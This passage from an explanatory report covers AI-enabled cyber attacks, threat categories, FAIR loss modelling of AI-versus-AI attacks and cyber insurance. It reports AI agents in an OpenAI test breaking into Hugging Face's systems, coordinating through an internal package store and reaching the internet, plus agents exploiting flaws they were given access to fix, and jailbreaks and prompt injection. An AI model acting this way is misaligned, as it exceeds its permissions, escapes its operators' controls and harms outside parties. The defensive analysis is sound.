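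MITRE has since added more AI entries to its ATT&CK catalogue. Version 20 came out on 13 October with "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026). The main part of the catalogue grew from 222 techniques to 227, and from 475 sub-techniques to 479. Rees's student guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new entries, both of which are ways of attacking an AI system. MITRE's summary of the release does not mention an entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack, the gap Anthropic had pointed out.

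ATT&CK could add an entry for scaffolding, though there is a reasonable argument against it. Hermes Codex reports MITRE's position that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not what the attacker is trying to do. Victims would also struggle to apply the entry, because someone who sees an intruder log in with a stolen password often can't tell whether a person or an agent typed it. However, ATT&CK already has entries for preparations that victims don't see, such as developing malware, and AI providers, at least, would be able to apply one for scaffolding.

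The updates will also make it harder to repeat Anthropic's study. Guru and colleagues found "defense evasion", the most common tactic in the study, in 84.4 per cent of the accounts. Version 19 split it into separate tactics for hiding from defences and for damaging them, so anyone comparing next year's attackers with these will first have to reclassify the old observations.

### Google and the Five Eyes agencies

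Google's reports became more alarming during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the benefit to attackers as "productivity gains" in research, social engineering and malware development. In September, SecurityWeek summarised the group's newest findings, saying that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of state-linked groups. The main example was TeamPCP's six-hour theft of credentials. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) relayed the message that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

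A criminal group can now reach many victims quickly, as TeamPCP did, but that speed isn't evidence that the group could break into one well-guarded ministry and stay unnoticed for a year, which is the sort of ability that used to distinguish states.

States are improving too. SecurityWeek's account of the September findings describes a Chinese group experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. Other Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups were using AI to research targets, write malware or translate messages meant to trick victims. Google's evidence supports the claim that criminals can do more than before, but gives little reason to think they are catching up with states.

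On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning to business leaders. *The AI shift in cyber risk* says that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and that businesses have months, not years, to prepare. The agencies presumably know of cases they can't discuss, but the statement is a call to action and includes no incidents or figures. The agencies also don't claim that criminals can now match states.

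The agencies advise exposing fewer systems, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting access and rehearsing for a break-in. They acknowledge that none of this is new. These measures help against all five categories of attacker, so a company can act on the warning without deciding whether the gap in capability between them is really narrowing.

### GREYVIBE, a state-aligned group with limited skill

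GREYVIBE, a Russian-speaking group with modest skills, used AI to do the kind of work spy agencies do. The Finnish security company WithSecure reported in May 2026 that the group had been attacking military, government, business and civilian targets in Ukraine since at least August 2025. In one campaign, it used fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs to put spyware on soldiers' devices. WithSecure found strong signs that the group had used ChatGPT, Gemini and an image generator to make its lures, write malware and prepare commands for computers it had already broken into.

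WithSecure rated GREYVIBE's sophistication as low to moderate. When it announced the research, it concluded that AI "is closing the capability gap" and that groups without the skills for such an operation can now run one.

AI did not fully make up for GREYVIBE's limited skill. The group could carry out attacks, but it protected itself poorly. Its LegionRelay malware, which WithSecure thinks a language model helped to write, had design flaws that let the company watch the attackers at work for months. The attackers also uploaded test versions of their malware to public sites where security researchers routinely look, and gave early files names such as "totallyunsus". A more experienced group would probably have avoided these mistakes.

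GREYVIBE is hard to place in a ranking by capability because it apparently serves a state's interests but shows less skill than would be expected of a state. It may also belong to two categories, since some of its malware turned up in unrelated criminal campaigns and it installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines. WithSecure has moderate confidence that the group has ties to cybercrime, but can't tell whether Russia has absorbed former criminals, gives them tasks or mixes them with its own staff.

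WithSecure connected GREYVIBE to Russian interests through its choice of victims, the information it collected and its Moscow working hours. The group's low sophistication only made it seem less likely to be an ordinary state group. AI may also make other technical clues less useful. WithSecure points out that a group that can keep generating new malware has less need to reuse old code, which is one clue investigators use to connect attacks.

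### What still separates states from the rest

In Anthropic's September report, the Russian group GTG-20006 and suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters used similar tools but behaved very differently. ShinyHunters steals data and threatens to publish it. In one case, an affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

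The criminals and the Russians sometimes stole similar data. The criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology provider, and the Russians took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. The criminals then put the data on a public website to force the company to pay. Anthropic reports no demand from the Russians, who in other operations tried to keep victims from noticing them. Motive still separates these attackers, but a victim may not be able to tell which kind it faces until a ransom demand arrives or fails to arrive.

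Attackers also still differ in patience. Google has described a Chinese espionage campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions in North America that lasted several years. A criminal could now leave an AI agent inside a network for months with little human labour. But he would have little reason to do so if he could sell the data or demand a ransom today, and every extra week gives the victim another chance to discover him.

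States also have intelligence from other sources and people who can use what they steal. GTG-20006 combined hotel guests' records with data from their devices to choose further targets, particularly people connected with Ukraine. A criminal could copy the method, but a government can add informants, intercepted calls and the results of earlier break-ins, which an AI subscription doesn't provide. A government can also pass a stolen drone design to engineers or an army, while a criminal would have to find a buyer.

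A state's hackers seldom risk arrest while they stay in their own country. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and the access tokens for several messaging bots, mistakes that can lead police to a suspect. An intelligence officer who made the same mistakes might lose the operation but would probably avoid arrest. Criminals may also be safe if they live in a country that refuses to extradite them. Immunity therefore helps explain why some attackers continue after they are exposed, but it is weak evidence that they work for a government.

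Money may also preserve a gap in capability. Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain with states that can adapt models or build their own systems, while most other groups rely on commercial or open-source tools. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 both used Claude, a commercial product, so at least some state-linked groups use the same models as everyone else. But states that have built something better would not appear in an AI company's records, so these cases are limited evidence against the forecast.

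All this suggests keeping a threat model's categories but changing how it scores capability. AI supplies expertise and replaces some labour, but it can't easily supply opportunities, such as a recruit inside a supplier, which NIST also counts as part of capability. A hospital could therefore score criminals, hacktivists and opportunists higher for expertise than it would have in 2024, and rely more on NIST's separate scales for intent and targeting to tell attackers apart. It would then plan for a competent intruder in every category, and use motive to predict which records the intruder would want and how long the intrusion would last.

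## Why risk models leave out AI-versus-AI attacks

A company that expects a competent intruder still has to decide how much to spend on keeping it out. Risk analysts estimate what the intruder would cost the company in an average year, so managers can compare an attack on an AI agent with a warehouse fire or a lawsuit. If nobody estimates the cost of a particular adversary, the company will probably spend little on defending against it.

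### From an attacker to a sum of money

One established method for making these estimates is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In its simplest form, the calculation is:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

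The first two factors together give the loss event frequency, which is how many times per year a threat is expected to cause a loss. FAIR calls the chance of success "susceptibility", while the Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* calls it "vulnerability" and describes it as the percentage of attempts that cause losses.

Analysts can break the number of attempts down into how often an attacker is in a position to act and the probability that it then does. For a rational attacker, that probability depends on the value, effort and risk it sees in attacking. Susceptibility depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, and FAIR rates both against the whole population of attackers. For example, a control rated between the 70th and 90th percentiles should stop every attacker below the 70th and none above the 90th.

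The loss also has two parts. Primary losses, such as the cost of investigating the attack, follow directly from it. Secondary losses, such as a regulator's fine or lost customers, come from other people's reactions. Analysts don't have to estimate every layer, and they can use their own logs, industry data or expert judgement.

### Ten human attempts and 5,000 by an AI

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an agent that answers customers' questions and can read their records. Each successful attack on the agent costs the company $200,000. Human attackers make 10 attempts a year and succeed 2 per cent of the time:

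10 × 2% × $200,000 = $40,000 a year

An AI attacker makes 5,000 attempts and succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time:

5,000 × 0.2% × $200,000 = $2 million a year

The AI is a tenth as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it makes 500 times as many attempts, so the expected loss is 50 times as large.

This calculation leaves out whether the attempts depend on each other. If they are independent, the AI attacker has a 99.995 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the year. If every attempt instead relies on the same flaw, and there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the agent has it, then either all 5,000 attempts succeed or none do, and the chance of any loss is only 0.2 per cent. The analyst enters the same numbers in both cases, because each attempt still has a 0.2 per cent chance of success.

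The expected loss remains $2 million in both cases, because the second case includes a 1-in-500 chance of losing $1 billion. That is unrealistic, since the company would presumably switch the agent off long before the five-thousandth theft. The results change if it always stops the attack after one success:

| Attacker | Chance of any loss in the year | Expected loss if every success costs $200,000 | Expected loss if the attack ends after one success |
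|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 10 independent attempts | 18% | $40,000 | About $36,600 |
| AI, 5,000 independent attempts | 99.995% | $2,000,000 | About $200,000 |
| AI, 5,000 attempts that rely on one flaw | 0.2% | $2,000,000 | $400 |

In the last column, the AI attacker could be more than five times as costly as the humans or about one-ninetieth as costly. An analyst who doesn't know how much the attempts depend on each other can't tell which attacker deserves more of the budget.

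Nobody has measured how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts in real attacks on companies' agents. Developers' tests of repeated prompt injection come closest, but they test a model, and a company's agent also has its own permissions, filters and supervisors. A company could get some evidence by attacking its own agent and recording how often at least one attempt has worked after 10, 100 and 1,000 tries. If that rate barely rises after the first ten tries, the attempts probably rely on much the same weakness.

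### No row for the attacker

A company's risk register, its list of the risks it tracks, might have no figure for AI-versus-AI attacks for any of several independent reasons. The register may have no row for an AI attacker, or the company's list of assets may not include its AI agents. There may be no past losses to count. Investigators may have filed past incidents under other causes, or the losses may have fallen on someone outside the company.

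FAIR itself allows for an AI attacker. Its threat agents may be "human, animal, technological, or natural", and they can act by accident or on purpose. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* recommends defining FAIR scenarios from a list of agent threats by OWASP, a software security organisation. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. But these are kinds of attack, so an analyst can write a scenario for each without considering whether a person or an AI would carry it out.

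FAIR's account of why attackers act fits AI attackers less well. An analyst can guess how valuable a company's data would be to a ransomware operator such as the one behind JadePuffer. But before July 2026, nobody at Hugging Face could have estimated how much hundreds of test-taking agents would value access to its servers. Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the number of attempts directly, which FAIR allows.

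AI attackers are harder to fit into the statistics that analysts use to put numbers in risk models. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which uses incident data from almost a hundred contributors, sorts threat actors into external, internal and partner. Its examples of external actors are criminal groups, lone hackers, former employees and governments, along with acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance. Its internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff. Neither list mentions AI systems, so an investigator would probably attribute an AI system's attack to whoever was running it.

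Risk models also have no obvious place for an agent that causes trouble inside its own company. According to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that internal agents now commonly cause unintended events that security teams have to handle. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), published with the security company Netskope, argues that most organisations' security tools date from a time when only humans acted on their systems.

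Risk models therefore lack a row for AI-versus-AI attacks because of weak records and analysts' habits. A company that uses FAIR could add the row today, though it would have trouble finding numbers to put in it.

### Agents missing from the list of assets

FAIR measures the loss from harm to an asset, so a company can't estimate the risk to an agent it doesn't know about. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) reports a survey in which 71 per cent of organisations used AI tools that could reach core business systems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the organisations it studied were actively securing "non-human identities", the accounts that agents and other software use. It says these accounts can be hard to inventory and often have high privileges.

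Employees also use AI that their employer may never have approved. Verizon classes 45 per cent of employees as regular users of AI on their work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. It also found that 67 per cent of the people who use AI services on those devices do so through non-corporate accounts.

This evidence is indirect. A company may list an agent correctly and still fail to restrict it, and many of the employees Verizon counted were probably using chatbots rather than agents. FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* says many enterprises struggle to say which AI products they use, but also that most have made real progress on inventories of approved tools.

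An inventory that starts out complete can go out of date. The same article gives the example of an AI platform that passes a thorough security review and then spreads to departments the reviewers never considered, taking in new kinds of sensitive data. The platform would still be in the inventory, but its estimated loss would be too low.

### No loss history

Analysts usually estimate how often an event will happen from how often it has happened before. They have almost no past AI-versus-AI attacks to count, because the only clear case so far is a laboratory experiment.

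The main breach statistics are also too old to include the best-known attacks by autonomous agents. The latest incidents in Verizon's data are from October 2025, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges that the data predates the newest frontier models. IBM (2026) surveyed 602 organisations about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. JadePuffer and the Hugging Face intrusion came a few months later.

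More data exist on attacks on AI systems by attackers of any kind. IBM puts the average loss at $5.89 million from prompt injection and $6.07 million from model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. About one in five of the 602 organisations reported a breach of an AI system, so each average is based on some fraction of roughly 120 organisations. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* says that one in five organisations reported an agent-related breach. That survey had only about 160 respondents, and the company behind it has an interest in agent security.

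These figures help an analyst estimate the size of a loss, but not how many attempts an AI attacker will make. IBM also reports that breaches involving attackers' use of AI cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches in general. Some of that difference may come from who the victims were rather than from the attackers' use of AI. IBM found that 62 per cent of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, with financial services and energy among the most affected, and breaches in financial services average $6.3 million.

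Analysts can make a FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimate without historical loss data by asking experts for a range, but the range may be too wide for a manager to act on. This lack of data explains why risk models leave out AI-versus-AI attacks better than a missing row in the threat table does, because adding a row takes a few minutes and building up a record of losses takes years.

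### Incidents filed under other causes

Breach statistics may already include some AI-versus-AI attacks without labelling them as such. IBM counts attacks that use AI separately from attacks on AI. It found that attackers had used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, and that more than 20 per cent of organisations had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications. An AI-versus-AI attack belongs in both groups, but IBM gives no figure for the overlap.

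The overlap can't be calculated from the two percentages, because one is a share of malicious breaches and the other is a share of organisations. Even the true overlap would include cases with a human attacker, such as a fraudster who used a cloned voice to gain access to a company's chatbot.

Investigators also tend to record how an attacker got in. In IBM's data, the most common causes of breaches of AI systems were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and cloud misconfigurations (27 per cent). If an AI attacker had found one of those misconfigurations, the entry "cloud misconfiguration" would be correct and useful to whoever had to fix it, but it would contain no information about the attacker.

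A NIST slide deck on AI incident response also puts attacks on AI systems and harm caused by AI in separate classes, and Darktrace treats them as separate topics in its survey findings.

Verizon's system comes closer to what is needed because it records the actor and the asset separately. If it listed AI systems among the actors, it could count AI-versus-AI attacks. Investigators would still have to recognise these attacks, and Verizon itself wonders whether a victim would notice an attacker's use of AI. Some cases may well have been misfiled, but it isn't possible to say how many.

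### Losses that fall on others

A company's risk model counts the company's own losses. Under FAIR, harm to outsiders enters the calculation only if they react in a way that costs the company money, for instance by suing it.

In another invented example, an AI attacker jailbreaks a company's chatbot, and criminals use its answers to defraud people of $1 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the company will have to compensate the victims in full, its analyst enters an expected loss of $100,000 in the risk model. The victims lose the full $1 million, but they would call it fraud and might never learn that a chatbot was involved. Economists call a cost that falls on somebody else an externality, and Darapaneni and colleagues extend the idea to an "externality of action" for AI systems that act.

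The Hugging Face intrusion shows how unevenly such losses can fall. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or the availability of its products, while Hugging Face had to clean up after the break-in. OpenAI did rebuild some of its research systems and stop training the model that had done most of the damage. If OpenAI had done a FAIR analysis before the test, it could have counted those losses but would have missed most of Hugging Face's.

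This explanation works well for jailbreaks, where the harm mostly happens outside the company. It doesn't explain why a company would leave out attacks that hijack its agent's permissions, since the company would lose its own money or data.

### When an unknown becomes zero

FAIR multiplies its factors, as most methods of estimating risk do. Guru and colleagues give the traditional equation as threat × vulnerability × impact and point out that if any factor is zero, the risk is zero.

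Zero is sometimes the right answer, since a company with no AI agents can't lose money through one, however many attackers there are. But zero is misleading when an analyst enters it because nobody knows the number. In the worked example, an analyst who had never seen an AI attacker might enter zero attempts a year, which would reduce the expected loss from $2 million to zero. A manager reading the result couldn't tell that the zero meant "unknown".

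The risk score that Guru and colleagues designed for Anthropic adds its components, so a zero in one doesn't reduce the total to zero. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself. On an invented scale of 0 to 10, this user might score 0 for intent, 9 for capability and 9 for potential damage. Multiplying these scores gives zero, but adding them gives 18 out of 30, which is high enough for somebody to take a look. Adding also prevents a total of zero for an attacker who has built working malware but scores zero for impact because there is no known victim.

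Adding points suits Anthropic because it wants to know which accounts deserve attention. It doesn't help a company set a budget, because the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed and can't be converted into money. An account that scores 60 won't necessarily cause twice the loss of one that scores 30. Adding also gives a company with no agents points for the skill of its potential attackers, when its score should be zero.

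For a budget, it is better to keep multiplying and replace the unknown with a range, which is one way FAIR suggests expressing uncertainty. If the AI attacker might make 10 to 5,000 attempts and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss is between $4,000 and $2 million a year. That range is frustratingly wide, but the manager can see from it that the number of attempts is worth finding out.

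### How rare the omission is

Organisations do pay attention to the risk to their AI systems. In February 2026 the company Arkose surveyed 300 enterprise leaders, and Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* reports that only 10 per cent of organisations did not track AI-agent risk separately. SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 64 per cent of organisations said they assess the security of their AI tools. According to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, IBM's 2025 study found that four in five organisations were assessing the risk of model evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that a model will misjudge.

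EY found that 96 per cent of security leaders consider AI-enabled attacks a significant threat. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, summarised by the security company Zenity, 78 per cent of organisations reported confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks.

So most organisations seem to know about both AI attackers and AI targets, but these figures don't show how many have calculated an expected loss for either, let alone for an attack by one AI on another. An organisation could truthfully say that it tracks agent risk separately even if its only record of that risk were a spreadsheet line marked "high".

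The tracking doesn't seem to go very deep. The Arkose respondents put about 6 per cent of their security budgets towards AI-agent risk, although 97 per cent expected a serious agent-driven incident within a year. Leaders may also overestimate what their staff have in place. In the SANS survey, 50 per cent of leaders believed they had a formal AI risk programme, but only 36 per cent of practitioners agreed. When asked how their priorities had changed over the past year, 63 per cent of leaders in the survey said they had moved towards using AI for defence and 16 per cent towards protection against AI-enabled threats. Only 57 security chiefs took part, so 16 per cent is about nine people.

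The claim that organisations rarely estimate losses from AI-versus-AI attacks separately is therefore plausible but unproven. The omission is easier to show in published breach statistics, because neither Verizon nor IBM provides a figure that an analyst could use for such an estimate.

### Which assumptions to drop

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming in their threat models that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed in a straight line, or are limited by the attention and coordination of individual people.

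Each of these assumptions can lower a FAIR estimate. If the analyst assumes attackers get tired, the estimated number of attempts will be too low. If the analyst assumes attacks proceed in a straight line and rates each weakness separately, the estimated chance of success may be too low, because agents can combine several minor weaknesses into a serious one. If the analyst expects an attack to pause whenever its operator goes home, the estimated loss may be too small.

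Coordination also makes attempts less independent. Once one of OpenAI's agents had found a way into Hugging Face, the others could copy it. A group like that may fail thousands of times and then succeed hundreds of times in a few hours, so an annual average describes such a year poorly.

OpenAI's main advice on defence is to protect each important asset with several independent controls. For example, if two such controls each let through 1 attempt in 100, only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. Ten human attempts would then have a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one success, while 5,000 attempts by an AI would have a 39 per cent chance. But if both controls rely on the same password, an attacker who steals it gets past both.

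OpenAI's own systems had this weakness. Its agents were supposed to get software packages from an internal store, and many shared a single credential for it. They used the store as their message board and then as their route to the internet. OpenAI now recommends that organisations assume an attacker may go after the controls themselves, and that they keep testing their defences with their own AI agents, because gaps open whenever a system changes.

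OpenAI has a commercial interest in its advice to adopt more AI for defence. Its advice about assumptions has better support because it follows from what the agents did, much of which outside investigators have confirmed. OpenAI calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat but doesn't estimate how often they will happen, so an analyst who follows its advice still has to guess the number of attempts.

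OpenAI also says basic measures such as limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication remain vital. Verizon reaches a similar conclusion from older data, Anthropic's records of 793 malicious users. Less than 2.5 per cent of the techniques these users used AI for were rare, and Verizon judged that AI mostly speeds up attacks defenders already know how to detect.

### Counting the same loss twice

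A company may not need a separate line for AI attackers in its risk model if familiar defences also work against them. An agent that has no access to customers' medical records can't leak them to a person or to an AI. A company that already has a line for "agent leaks customer records" might count the same records twice if it added another for leaks to AI attackers.

Kovrr, which sells tools for quantifying risk, recommends building the risk register around losses, listing attack types as possible causes of each loss, and estimating severity once per agent. One advantage is that the register doesn't have to change every time somebody revises the list of attack types.

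The objection is correct when the existing figure already covers every attacker. If a company bases its estimate on all the leaks that similar agents have suffered, whoever caused them, the estimate already includes any leaks caused by AI attackers, and a second line would count them again.

It is wrong when the existing figure covers only human attackers, which will be the case if the analyst based that figure on incidents from before AI attackers were common. In the worked example, the company's register would show $40,000 and leave out the other $2 million. Adding the two figures wouldn't count anything twice, because the AI's attempts are in addition to those by humans.

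The objection also overlooks the fact that some controls work much better against one kind of attacker than another. This table uses the worked example, with independent attempts and a cost of $200,000 for every success:

| Control | Yearly saving against humans | Yearly saving against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attackers after a combined 20 attempts a year | $0 | $1,992,000 |
| Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
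| Restricting the agent so that a success costs $20,000 | $36,000 | $1,800,000 |

A company that considered only human attackers would restrict the agent's permissions but wouldn't limit attempts. If it also considered the AI attacker, limiting attempts would become the most valuable of the three controls, unless the attacker could get around the limit by opening new accounts.

Limiting the number of attempts doesn't reduce the expected loss if every attempt relies on the same flaw and the attack ends after the first success. The AI attacker then needs only one try, so the expected loss is $400 whether it is allowed 20 attempts or 5,000. Restricting the agent's permissions would still cut that to $40. A company that doesn't know whether attempts are independent should probably restrict permissions first, since that reduces the loss by 90 per cent in either case.

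The most sensible arrangement is one line for each kind of loss, with separate estimates underneath for attempts by people and by AI systems. The company then estimates the cost of a leak only once and can still see which controls depend on the kind of attacker. It also has somewhere to record AI attempts when they start to appear in its logs, and it can begin with a wide range and narrow it as evidence comes in. This arrangement doesn't account for a single attack that hits many companies at once, which matters more to an insurer than to any one company.

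## How cyber insurers treat attacks by and on AI

Cyber insurers take on the losses of many companies in return for premiums, and their policies typically cover ransoms, interrupted business, system recovery, investigations and legal costs. The world market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August. If insurers charged more to cover attacks by one kind of adversary, or refused to cover them, that category would have a market price. States are the clearest example so far, because many policies exclude some of their attacks.

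### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a list of eight conditions published in 1982 to six and applies them to eight sample risks. None of those risks is an AI-versus-AI attack, so the last column of this table is an inference from the six conditions.

| Condition | Why an insurer needs it | AI-versus-AI attack |
|---|---|---|
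| Chance | Nobody can insure a loss that is sure to happen | Doubtful if the attacker can keep trying until it succeeds |
| Measurable probability and severity | To set the premium | Poorly met, for lack of past losses |
| Independent losses | So that good and bad luck average out | Not met where many firms run the same model |
| Bounded maximum loss | To survive the worst year | Met for each policy, but not for all of them together |
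| Affordable premium | So that companies buy the policy | Depends on the four conditions above |
| No intent by the insured | So that nobody profits from causing a loss | Met for a victim, arguable for a company whose own agent attacks |

Whether a loss meets the condition about chance depends partly on how a company has set up its agent. An agent that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages out is open to data theft through prompt injection. Programmers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". A persistent AI attacker could make an eventual loss from such an agent almost certain. Leung and colleagues think the owner should remove one of the three abilities before relying on insurance, and an insurer could make this a condition of cover.

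Even insurers that already sell AI cover have trouble measuring the risk. None of the AI products in the study has a published claims history showing how losses develop, and two of the main sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been in the business for less than two policy years. But Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance grew before much claims data existed, with insurers relying on scenarios and estimates of each customer's exposure. Poor data may therefore make AI cover narrow or expensive without making it impossible.

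The condition about intent matters most when the attacker is the insured company's own AI. OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face, but it had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test. If OpenAI had held a policy covering such claims, the insurer could have called this reckless, but that would probably have been a weak reason to refuse payment, since companies buy liability insurance largely to cover their own carelessness.

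### What insurers advertise

Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products advertise some kind of AI cover, six are older types of policy, such as standard cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. The researchers found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product. The insurer claims to cover the threat in 52.7 per cent of those 461 and excludes it in 19.7 per cent. The other 27.5 per cent are "silent".

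Silent AI exposure is a loss caused through AI that falls under an insurance policy written without AI in mind. The term comes from "silent cyber", which insurers began to worry about after the 2017 NotPetya malware led to claims under policies written without cyber attacks in mind.

The 52.7 per cent figure measures advertised cover. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, although the contract might limit or contradict the page's promises. They chose this rule because anyone can check a public page, while contracts are mostly private. They accept that a stricter rule would have found much less cover and treat their figure as an upper limit.

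The figure also depends on the choice of products. A new policy with a handful of customers counts as much as a standard cyber policy that thousands of companies hold. Two products, from AIUC and the insurer Coalition, account for 85 of the 243 combinations with claimed cover. The percentage therefore can't show how likely a typical company is to have cover.

A companion study compared the advertised cover with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Insurers advertise seven products as covering model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. They advertise only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Insurers may find drift easier to price, because a customer can measure a model's accuracy and agree on a threshold.

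Three of the 55 threats come close to describing an AI attacker:

| Threat | Products that claim cover | Silent | Exclude | Standard cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents | 5 | 2 | 3 | No public position |
| AI worms | 5 | 1 | 2 | Claims cover |
| AI offensive operations | 3 | 0 | 0 | Claims cover |

An AI worm resembles attacks that cyber insurers already know, because it spreads between AI systems much as older worms spread between computers. A rogue agent may belong to the insured company and have permission to be on its systems, which could explain why standard cyber insurers take no public position on rogue agents.

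None of the 55 threats is defined by a human category of attacker, such as a state, a gang or a hacktivist. Most are techniques or failures. Even the entry for AI worms doesn't distinguish between a worm released by a criminal and one that nobody intended. The study therefore can't show whether insurers would treat the same attack differently if an AI had carried it out instead of a person.

### State-backed attacks

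Insurers distinguish states from other attackers. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, issued requirements for how its insurers' cyber policies should deal with state-backed attacks. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) explains that Lloyd's did this because a state may attack to disrupt another state, and so may design its attacks to cause failures across a whole economy. An insurer would then face claims from a large share of its customers at once.

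The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, publishes model clauses. The strictest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), excludes losses from war and from any state "cyber operation". *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2025) is milder. It excludes a cyber operation only if the state carried it out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one, or if it had a "major detrimental impact" on another state's security, defence or essential services. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025) is milder still, because its major-impact exclusion does not apply to the insured's computers outside the affected state.

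Under the third clause, a cyber operation occurs when a state, or someone acting under its "direction" or "control", uses one computer system to disrupt another, or to copy, change or destroy information in it. Espionage and theft therefore count as well as sabotage. The next table applies the clauses to four attacks, assuming an insurer could prove what investigators have reported. The victims' actual policies may have had different wording.

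| Attack | Clause No. 1 | Clause No. 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage, attributed to China | Excluded | Not excluded, unless a state suffered major harm |
| The Binance theft of October 2026, which the FBI attributes to North Korea | Excluded | Not excluded, unless a state suffered major harm |
| Handala's attack on Stryker, attributed to Iran | Excluded | Excluded if it was part of Iran's war |
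| The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Under the first clause, whether the insurer pays the victim depends only on the category of attacker, while the third clause still covers the victim of an ordinary state-backed theft.

The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Under the third clause, both sides must consider "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. An earlier version of the fourth, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), made that government's view the "primary but not exclusive factor". Some insurers' own clauses have no attribution rule. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) gives one by the insurer Beazley as an example and notes that insurers who use it must explain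 to Lloyd's how they would handle attribution.

Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) predicted that attribution would be the most likely cause of disputes between insurers and customers. AI has probably made these disputes harder to settle, because an attack's sophistication is no longer good evidence that a state was behind it. A report from an AI provider may help, but a court would presumably want to see the grounds for its attribution, and Anthropic published none for attributing GTG-1002 to China.

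The words "direction" and "control" are also open to dispute. A government can approve of a group's activities, as Russia allegedly did with NoName057(16), without directing its attacks. A similar question arises if an intelligence service sends an autonomous AI agent to attack one ministry and the agent breaks into a shipping company on its own initiative. The service no longer controls the agent in any practical sense, but an insurer could argue that the attack was still the use of a computer "by" a state.

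These difficulties mostly favour the customer. Lockton's *Cyber insurance*, a broker's guide, calls the thresholds intentionally stringent and says they aren't meant to help insurers avoid legitimate claims. No comparable clause singles out criminals or hacktivists, whose attacks cyber insurance ordinarily covers. A victim may therefore want its attacker to turn out to be a criminal, while an insurer that used the first clause would save money if the attacker were a state.

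### Agents that already have access

Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as an intruder breaking into a server or an employee stealing data without permission. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit that description well enough, since OpenAI's agents were outsiders with no right to enter. The fact that no person had chosen the target would make little difference to an insurance claim.

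A company's own agent is harder to fit in. Claims Journal gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has a real loss, but no hacker was involved and the agent had permission to be in the network, at least to begin with. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, said that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents, but that cases without a conventional attacker or a misused password are more difficult. (Armilla sells AI insurance that could fill such a gap.)

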